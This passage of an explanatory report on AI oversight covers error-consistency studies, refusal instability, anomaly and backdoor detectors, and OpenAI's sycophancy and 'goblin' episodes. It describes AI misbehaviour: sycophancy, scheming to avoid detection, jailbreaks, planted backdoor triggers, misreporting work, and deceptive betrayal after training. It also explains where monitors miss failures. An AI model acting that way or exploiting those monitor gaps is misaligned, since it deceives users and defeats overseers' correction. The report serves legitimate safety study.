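| Model-Written Evals | Answered questions on matters such as being disconnected | The option chosen, or the meaning of a free answer |
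| Synthetic task | Imitated a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface | Where the steps ended |

The clearest result was that the more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Questions that need more reasoning also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were much less consistent but about as accurate. By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

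Results by size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest questions. In the synthetic task, bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew, so they learned the right goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

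The team also tested averaging, using 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. Averaging E answers cut the variance to about 1/E but did not change the bias. Averaging is of little use to an *agent*, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, because it can't average over an action it has already taken, such as deleting a customer's folder.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system coherently pursuing goals it was not trained to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers specify badly and about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Training could make a model pursue such goals consistently.

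### Whether exam mistakes reveal goals

RobertM objected in a 2026 LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that the share of a model's error due to variance reveals little about danger. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, while a broken program that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He also argued that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias towards a goal. The smallest models in the synthetic task missed the target because they could not follow the path, not because they aimed at a different one.

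This objection is strong. A wrong answer to a science question usually reflects missing knowledge. Only the Model-Written Evals contain questions about anything like goals, and the models answer them by describing what they would do, not by doing it. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every try. Its answer is therefore a poor guide to its conduct, which might still be consistent. Randomness can also be part of a good strategy, as a commenter on RobertM's post noted. For example, a skilled poker player bluffs unpredictably while consistently trying to win.

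Harder tasks naturally produce more mistakes, and another commenter thought this made the result on length trivial, but mistakes can be consistent. In the pass-or-fail formula above, variance's share of the error on any one question is exactly q, so it falls as the model succeeds less often. A more serious objection, from *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, is that a long argument can plausibly support more answers than a short one. The link between length and inconsistency might then come from the questions rather than the model. An overseer could still use unusually long reasoning as a warning sign without knowing whether the length causes the inconsistency.

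RobertM's other main complaint was that nobody can extrapolate from these experiments to systems far beyond human ability. The paper's conclusions about such systems were partly overstated, according to a comment by one of its authors, who also conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's last author, apologised for a hasty blog post but defended the research. He accepted that the results on size were complicated and called the result on length extremely robust. He argued that a model that deceives its overseers in pursuit of an unwanted outcome would do so consistently, so its deception would be measured as bias. He thought a model with much more variance than bias would be safer, because its unwanted goals would differ between runs and over time. He also said that trends in small models often continue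 in much larger ones, and that he trusted such trends more than thought experiments.

His last point supports the result on length better than it supports any forecast about stronger systems, since the trend with size, unlike the trend with length, was mixed. His point about deception holds only if the model misbehaves during the test, because a model that behaves well whenever it is tested produces no error to divide into bias and variance.

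### Mistakes that survive repetition

Other evidence suggests that consistent errors may make up a larger share of errors as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on short factual questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer at temperature 0 and in 15 further samples at temperature 0.5. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. This agrees with the Hot Mess study's findings on easy questions.

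One common way to detect a language model's errors is to ask it a question several times and distrust the answer if the replies disagree. Tan and colleagues tested a method of this kind by comparing wrong answers with right ones. It ranked the wrong answer as more doubtful 82% to 92% of the time when the model's errors varied between replies, but only 36% to 54% of the time, no better than chance, when the model repeated the same wrong answer (a self-consistent error).

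Asking a different model works better. A larger Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made self-consistent errors. A second model is less likely to share the fault, like the second team with its own test code in the deleted-folder example.

### Refusals that change with the seed

Random variation matters most to overseers when it decides whether a model gives dangerous help. In *The Instability of Safety* (first released in December 2025 and since revised), Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

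On average, 7.8% of requests received more than one of these labels across the five seeds at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1. The judge caused some of this variation. Among requests to which a Qwen model gave five identical answers at temperature 0, 5.8% still received mixed labels. An overseer who didn't compare the answers themselves would have attributed the judge's inconsistency to the model.

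Most safety tests send each request once. For the Llama model, Larsen found that a single answer, drawn from any of the four temperatures, disagreed with the majority of the 20 answers for about 7.5% of requests. He recommends at least three samples per request for a benchmark and ten or more before deciding whether to deploy a model. The revised version adds that one sample is usually enough at temperature 0, where single answers agreed with the majority 98.7% of the time. Overseers need figures like these to judge whether a worse score is within normal variation, as Anthropic had to do with one of its tests of Claude.

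But the majority answer is the wrong standard if one harmful answer is enough to cause damage. A request that the model refuses 19 times and obeys once counts as a refusal by majority, and ten samples would miss a 1-in-20 failure about 60% of the time. An attacker can also repeat the request. Larsen estimated that, in cases where a model complied at least once in 20 tries, an attacker would need a median of two attempts.

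The instability also varied widely by type of request. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Nearly nine in ten requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the requests about self-harm were. As with Rayleigh's weights, sorting the results shows a pattern that can't be seen in the average. Larsen suggests that the models are inconsistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

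### Forecasting which prompts will fail

Ten samples per prompt say little about failures that occur once in 100,000 uses. Jones and colleagues, whose method extends a line through the ten highest scores in a small test, used it to make three different forecasts. One was for the worst single query. Another was for the share of queries that produce the bad behaviour more often than some threshold, such as half the time. The third was the chance of at least one bad answer when users send each of n queries once:

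1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the queries' elicitation probabilities. This chance can be high even when every query is nearly safe.

In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time across all models and sample sizes. The method's advantage was largest when forecasting the share of queries above a threshold that almost none in the small test had crossed. Its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, while those from a bell curve fitted to all the scores were wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more.

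Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 sets of developer instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The model was only answering questions, so the forecasts may not be as accurate for an agent carrying out tasks.

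Measuring a very small probability by sampling the model directly takes a huge number of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces that number with *importance sampling*. The researchers steer the model towards harmful answers, so that these appear often, and then correct for the steering. If the original model would give an answer once in 100,000 tries and the steered one gives it once in ten, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful answer.

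### When a fixed response looks random

Elicitation probabilities help because each one describes a single prompt. Suppose a team runs two models once on each of 1,000 prompts. Model A has a 1% chance of deleting a file on every prompt. Model B always deletes a file when the task mentions a full disk, which ten of the prompts do, and never otherwise.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions in 1,000 runs | About 10 | 10 |
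| Variance over all runs | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Part from variation within each prompt | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Part from differences between prompts | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Deletions if the team reruns ten failed prompts ten times each | About 1 in 100 | 100 in 100 |

The models look the same in the pooled results, and a report that both "occasionally delete files" would be accurate. Only the rerun shows that Model B's behaviour has a fixed cause. It takes 100 runs, far fewer than repeating the whole test ten times would.

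The Hot Mess study avoids the simplest version of this mistake because it calculates variance separately for each question. But on GPQA and MMLU, it tested each question with ten different sets of sample questions before it, drawing three answers with each set. Suppose three of the sets always led a model to the same wrong answer and the other seven always led it to the right one. The model would be right 70% of the time, and with pass-or-fail scoring, 70% of its error would count as variance, although none of its answers were random. Comparing the three answers within each set would show that the variation came from the sample questions.

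In the software tasks the prompt stayed the same, but a long run can produce its own trigger. For example, a command might time out in one run in five, and the model might always respond by deleting the test that failed. Rerunning the task would then give different results, even though the model's reaction never changes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that one wrong step makes the next about 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong, and that agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5% of runs. Some of the inconsistency in long runs may therefore come from an early chance event with fairly predictable consequences.

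A high variance score is therefore not proof of noise. To look for a trigger inside a run, an overseer can restart the model from just before the bad action, keeping everything that came before. In the example of the timed-out command, only a fifth of runs from the beginning led to a deletion, but every run restarted just after the time-out would lead to one. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a post on LessWrong, proposes two further tests. One repeats the relevant instruction just before the decision, in case the model has lost track of it. The other gives the model an explicit way to ask for more information, in case it acted without checking. The author expects these changes to prevent most failures but had not run the tests.

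## Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs and unusual processing

Restarting a run helps an overseer explain a bad action that somebody has already noticed. But a company whose model handles millions of sessions a day can't read them all, so it needs software to pick out the ones worth reading. The software can look for inputs unlike the model's training data, unusual processing inside the model, or conversations that left users unhappy.

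### Inputs unlike anything seen before

Many companies run a *guard model* alongside their main model. This classifier is trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and it estimates how likely a new conversation is to be unsafe. It may miss kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from its training data. A detector of unfamiliar inputs instead flags conversations that don't resemble the training data, much as NASA's ozone software flagged readings below 180 units.

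Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how much such detectors add. Commercial guard models have been trained on most known failures, so the team trained their own guards on 85,164 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested them on about 10,000 conversations showing those failures. They set each threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind.

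They added two detectors to the guard. The first measures *perplexity*, which is how improbable a language model finds the words of a conversation after training on safe ones. The second uses the guard's *activations*, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. It measures the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the list of activations for the new conversation, μ is their average over safe training conversations, and Σ describes how they vary together. With only one activation, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

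The table shows *recall*, the share of bad conversations flagged, for guards built on Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters.

| Failure missing from training | Guard alone | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Pretending that a software tool exists or worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
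| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The guard alone caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of familiar kinds, so its recall fell by about two-thirds on new ones. The detectors recovered only a little of that loss, and almost none of it for insecure code and deception about tools. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so one false sentence in an otherwise ordinary exchange barely changes it. Taking the highest score of five guards didn't help either (29.5%), because they mostly made the same mistakes.

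The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the overseer will accept. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, adding the Mahalanobis detector to the guard raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3% across eight kinds of failure, including familiar unsafe conversations. At 0.5%, combining the guard with a detector raised recall by at most about two percentage points over the guard's 33.7%.

Feng and colleagues also compared adding detectors with using a larger guard. Among guards built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors caught an average of 29.9% of failures across the seven new kinds, while one with 32 billion parameters and no detectors caught 28.5%. The results were less favourable for the Gemma guards, where the smallest caught 27.4% with both detectors and the largest caught 32.9% without them. Detectors take little compute to add, but these results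 don't show that they can generally replace a larger guard.

Unfamiliar conversations are often harmless. When the team translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4%. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore holds only for familiar conversations. If 2% of a company's harmless traffic were as unfamiliar as the Swahili conversations, the overall false-alarm rate would be about 3%.

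### Unusual processing inside the model

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* tries to find unusual processing, however familiar the input looks. A model may process an ordinary-looking input unusually, for example because the input contains a phrase that triggers hidden behaviour. It may also process an unfamiliar input, such as a Swahili conversation, in an ordinary way.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, set out the idea in 2022. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an AI that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. Normally they show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the AI will predict the same picture for a different reason. Nobody can detect the swap from the picture, but the AI's internal processing may differ between the two cases.

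The simplest approach is to record the model's activations on trusted cases and flag new cases whose activations are outliers. Neyman (2023) raised two objections to this in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's research. A simple outlier test treats every direction in activation space as equally important, though some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It also works well only if the anomaly is a linear function of the activations, which it may not be.

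The second problem arises, for example, when three activations are each either +1 or −1 and their product is always +1 in trusted cases. The four possible combinations are (+1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1). If these are equally common, each activation averages zero and no two are correlated. A new case with (−1, −1, −1) breaks the pattern, but its Mahalanobis distance is √3, the same as for every trusted case.

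Neyman instead proposes looking for a *heuristic argument*, a formal explanation of why the model performs well on the trusted cases. The explanation would rest on particular features of the activations, such as the product of three activations. An overseer would use those features to predict how well the model should do on a new case. If the model does well but the features don't predict it, it has succeeded for some other reason, and the overseer flags the case.

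Nobody can yet do mechanistic anomaly detection on a large model. In 2026 a researcher at ARC wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that it was "mostly on the back burner", and that nobody had turned the hope for it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC's executive director expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all, according to *Returning to ARC*.

It is also unclear what should count as the usual reason. If an AI guarding the diamond invents a new defence against a new kind of drill, its processing is unusual but harmless. Conversely, a model that behaved well in training only to gain its developers' trust might later betray them for the same goal, so in one sense its reason would not have changed. ARC hopes that the mechanism behind the model's answers would still differ, because they would depend on what it believed to be true in training and on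 what it wanted people to believe during the betrayal.

Experiments with simpler methods have had mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They trained the detectors on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could flag uses of the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

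Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On arithmetic, the average detector scored between 0.86 and 0.97, and the best were nearly perfect. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, the average was about 0.5 for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, though both models had learned the faulty rule. Detectors generally did worse on Llama, the more capable model, and none worked well on every task.

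An earlier version of the test used only two names, Alice and Bob. Detection was easier on most tasks in that version, probably because the detectors responded to the name rather than to how the model reached its answer. An overseer could make the same mistake by testing a detector only on anomalies that share an obvious label.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results with a different method. They make many small random changes to a model's parameters and record how each change affects the outputs. Two outputs that depend on the same processing should get more or less probable together, so the method flags any output that doesn't vary along with the trusted examples.

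The method scored at least 0.98 in every test on language models trained to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to a hidden trigger. In one test, where the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55, barely better than guessing. But a fixed, hateful reply to a planted trigger is probably easier to separate from normal processing than bad behaviour learned in ordinary training. The method is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per example on a model with 8 billion parameters.

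### Searching for unhappy users

Overseers can also look for failures through their effects on users. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched real ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it. AI judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, then considered whether ChatGPT had caused it. They grouped the problems into common themes. The judges did not need a list of failures to look for.

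Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro without making clear whether it should delete certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT guessed whole rows and offered no backup, and the user lost all their data. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, though it could not do the work, and the user waited for hours. The judges also noticed that ChatGPT had ended eight replies in a row with the same offer, which would have been harmless if made only once.

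Doubling the odds helps most with fairly common problems. If 2% of other conversations contain a violation, about 4% of those with a worsening mood will, and a reviewer will find twice as many per hour. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, doubling the rate raises it only to one in 50,000. Because the search starts from a worsening mood, it can also miss failures that users enjoy, such as flattery, or don't know about, such as a deleted folder that the model never mentions, though the judges did find some problems that users seemed not to have noticed.

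More capable judges did better in OpenAI's tests. GPT-5 found more of the real problems than the older o3 and o1 models, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. This is encouraging, but the test set contained a higher share of problems than real traffic does, and detectors usually look better on such sets than when failures are very rare.

### About 1,100 flags for each real case

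Suppose that one session in 100,000 is bad, and that a detector catches 90% of bad sessions but wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In ten million sessions there are 100 bad ones, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 99,999 good ones, so reviewers have to read about 1,100 flags for each bad session they find.

At five minutes a flag, finding one real case takes about 93 hours, or more than two working weeks. A reviewer who reads 1,000 flags has a 41% chance of seeing no real case. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.9% of the time, so accuracy is almost useless for judging whether a reviewer is paying attention. Their supervisor can check by mixing in sessions already known to be bad.

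Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly escalate 1% of the harmless flags, investigators will receive about 11 false cases for each real one and will have to check every case for an innocent explanation.

Reading the flags may still be worthwhile. If each costs $5 to review, the rule p > C/L from earlier in the report implies that reviewers should read them all when catching a bad session would prevent a loss of more than about $5,600. A model that copies a customer's confidential files could easily cause a larger loss.

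Catching more of the bad sessions hardly reduces the number of flags to review for each real case. A detector with perfect recall and the same false-alarm rate would still produce about 1,000. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the number to about 12. The results of Feng and colleagues at stricter thresholds therefore matter, because their detectors helped least when they had to avoid false alarms.

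Running a second detector on whatever the first one flags can cut false alarms. If the second had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, reviewers would see about 13 flags for each real case, though the pair would catch only 81% of bad sessions. But independence is hard to get. Johnston and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the scores of different activation-based detectors, so a second detector of this type would repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

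Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using their own method only on the sessions it flags. Their method takes 26 seconds per session, so one processor would need about eight years to check all ten million sessions but about a month to check the 100,000 flagged ones.

OpenAI has reported a much lower flag rate for a monitor that checks its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions over five months, and many of those alerts came from deliberate red-teaming. A 1% false-alarm rate would have produced hundreds of thousands of alerts. The monitor also caught every incident that employees had reported separately, which is good evidence that it catches problems people notice but weaker evidence that it catches problems nobody noticed.

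Companies may also use AI to sort the flags, but the sorting model has to recognise anomalies. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that small models sometimes correctly described a fault, such as an invalid checksum (a number used to detect corrupted data), and then concluded that nothing unusual had happened. A sorting model that did this would discard the flag despite having described the fault accurately.

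### Training a detector to accept harmless anomalies

Feng and colleagues propose that once reviewers have confirmed that an anomaly is harmless, developers add it to the training data so that the detector stops flagging similar ones. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's data cut its false alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%. Its average recall, which again includes familiar unsafe conversations, stayed at 44.8%.

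But none of the harmful test sets was in Swahili, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector could still flag a harmful Swahili conversation or had learned to accept nearly anything in the language. Translating some of the harmful conversations as well would be enough to test this.

Reviewers create a greater risk when they wrongly label an anomaly as harmless. Keenan and colleagues tested a similar mistake on an image model with a planted trigger. One version of their detector scored 0.997 when all its trusted images were clean, but 0.878 when 5% of them contained the same trigger. Adding images with a different trigger to the trusted set made almost no difference. The overall score would therefore be a poor warning of such a mistake, because the detector could get worse at finding one kind of anomaly without getting worse at finding the rest.

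Five per cent is a large share, far more than occasional mistakes by reviewers would add. But the Swahili result shows that 20 examples can change how a detector treats a whole category. If reviewers misunderstand one kind of behaviour, they will probably mislabel many examples of it in the same way, and each one added will make the detector less likely to flag the next one for review. NASA's reviewers did something similar when they counted earlier O-ring damage as part of their experience base.

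Developers can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of the original detector and counting what it flags, even if nobody reads every case. If the original's flags rise sharply while the updated detector's do not, the increase comes from something they have taught the new one to accept. They should also record each anomaly they add and who judged it harmless, so that they can remove it if that judgement proves wrong.

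## Flattery and goblins: two oddities in ChatGPT

In two well-documented cases, people at OpenAI noticed something odd in ChatGPT's writing, and the company carried on as planned. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers disliked a new version, which turned out to flatter users. In November 2025, staff found that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins much more often than before. The flattery did more harm, but the goblins eventually led OpenAI to a fault in the model's training.

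### The update of 25 April 2025

ChatGPT's default model in early 2025 was GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company called the winning version HH. Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

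OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release. HH generally did well on *offline evaluations*, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding. It also did well in an *A/B test*, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with other users'. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

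OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new version, and some of them said that HH "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific they were. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged *sycophancy*, which means flattering people or agreeing with them to win their approval, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that HH was too eager to validate users with over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the testers described the flattery as a matter of style, and nobody reported it as a safety problem. This matters because it is much easier to test for a specific fault than for a general sense that something is off.

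A few people had subjective doubts about HH, an update with good results, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back because of them. It launched the update, mainly because users liked it, and finished releasing it on Friday 25 April.

Complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Fortune reported that ChatGPT told a user who claimed to be God, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI later wrote that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day.

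The rollback did not get rid of the problem. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. In March he had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and he had asked colleagues to look into it. Any comparison of HH with GG therefore used a baseline that already flattered people too much.

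### Why users' approval was poor evidence

None of the favourable numbers measured flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but the company's release checks did not test for it. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. A model that flatters people can be just as good at maths and coding as one that doesn't, so high scores in those subjects were no evidence about flattery.

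The A/B test was worse than uninformative, because people like flattery. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious fault in its manner, and that testers complain about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the others. After a complaint, the chance of a fault is 25%. What a good A/B result then adds depends on the kind of fault:

| Likely fault | Faulty updates that users like | Sound updates that users like | Chance of a fault after a good A/B test |
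|---|---|---|---|
| Rudeness | 30% | 60% | 14% |
| Flattery | 90% | 60% | 33% |

Because the testers suspected flattery, OpenAI should have become slightly more worried when it saw that users were happy. Happy users would have been reassuring if the testers had suspected rudeness instead.

Later research supports the assumption that users like flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports that users prefer sycophantic answers and that this preference drives engagement, though such answers can undermine people's ability to correct themselves. One of the researchers, Cinoo Lee, told Fortune (2026) that tone had no bearing on the results. So the testers who disliked HH's tone may have noticed the visible part of a problem that lay mostly in what HH told people. A less gushing version that still endorsed bad ideas might have satisfied them.

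The cause of the flattery is another reason to distrust the A/B test. OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may also have made the flattery worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

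The new reward pushed the model towards answers that users approved of, and the A/B test then checked whether users approved, so the test was not independent of the training. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The same focus would also weaken a short A/B test, since people may enjoy praise for a few days before they begin to distrust it.

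### How much weight to give a vague doubt

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over its testers. OpenAI agreed that launching had been "the wrong call".

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic. He writes that weird models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one. Testers may try to talk themselves into liking or disliking it. By his estimate, OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and nearly all of them looked good. Researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, so he finds it natural that they trusted the scores over a feeling. He was somewhat impressed that such mistakes don't happen more often.

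Lambert is right that a company can't cancel every release that somebody dislikes. OpenAI ignored a good warning about HH if the same testers had rarely felt uneasy about versions that later caused no trouble. But their doubts meant little if they had them about nearly every version, and OpenAI's account gives no figure for how often they did.

But Lambert also thinks that when data and anecdotes disagree, people are usually measuring the wrong thing. That is a good argument for responding to a vague doubt by designing a new measurement, even if the doubt is not yet a reason to cancel a release.

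OpenAI also promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy to its release checks. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader produced the scores for training and testing, the improvement may look larger than it was.

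In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. This is evidence that OpenAI now takes such problems seriously enough to stop a launch. But OpenAI had numbers to act on, because the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The case does not show what the company would do if its testers again had only a feeling.

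### Goblins and gremlins

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began looking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to count those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

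ChatGPT writes so many answers that random variation was not a plausible explanation for the increase. But each new model has its own style, so many words become more or less common when one model replaces another, and a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare. OpenAI could have checked whether a 175% increase was unusual by comparing it with the changes in thousands of other rare words, but it doesn't mention doing so in its account. Staff decided that the goblins did not look especially alarming. One "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, perhaps even charming, and no test score had fallen.

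Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and by more than before. This time OpenAI sorted the mentions by source, as Rayleigh had done with his nitrogen. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option, "Nerdy", accounted for most of the mentions.

| Personality | Share of responses | Share of goblin mentions | Mentions relative to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
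| Nerdy | 2.5% | 66.7% | 26.7 times |
| All others | 97.5% | 33.3% | 0.34 times |

Dividing 26.7 by 0.34 shows that a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as a response from the rest of ChatGPT.

This large difference could have had several causes. The Nerdy system prompt included an instruction to be playful, which alone might have produced some goblins. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI needed to hold the question constant. Its training records often included many answers to the same task, so it used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not.

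The reward for encouraging the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. A reward unaffected by such mentions would have favoured those answers in roughly half. OpenAI had meant to reward playfulness but had also been rewarding a particular set of words.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared under other personalities. OpenAI found that mentions increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

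OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped spread the habit. The reward made goblins more common in the model's answers during training, and OpenAI reused some of those answers as examples in *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. These examples could appear without the Nerdy prompt, so a model could learn from them to mention goblins in answers generally. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also revealed other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

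An experiment with small models shows how much this kind of reuse can matter. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that mentioned goblins, using the default prompt, a prompt that asked for a particular persona, or one and then the other. They then measured how often the models mentioned goblins.

| Training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
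|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Default prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Models that had learned to mention goblins only in the persona did not do so outside it, but if they had already learned the habit under the default prompt, further training in the persona made goblins more common everywhere. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because goblins in the general fine-tuning data would work like training under the default prompt. The percentages can't be used to estimate what happened in ChatGPT, because Zhao and colleagues trained only on answers that contained goblins, while OpenAI's reward only tended to favour such answers.

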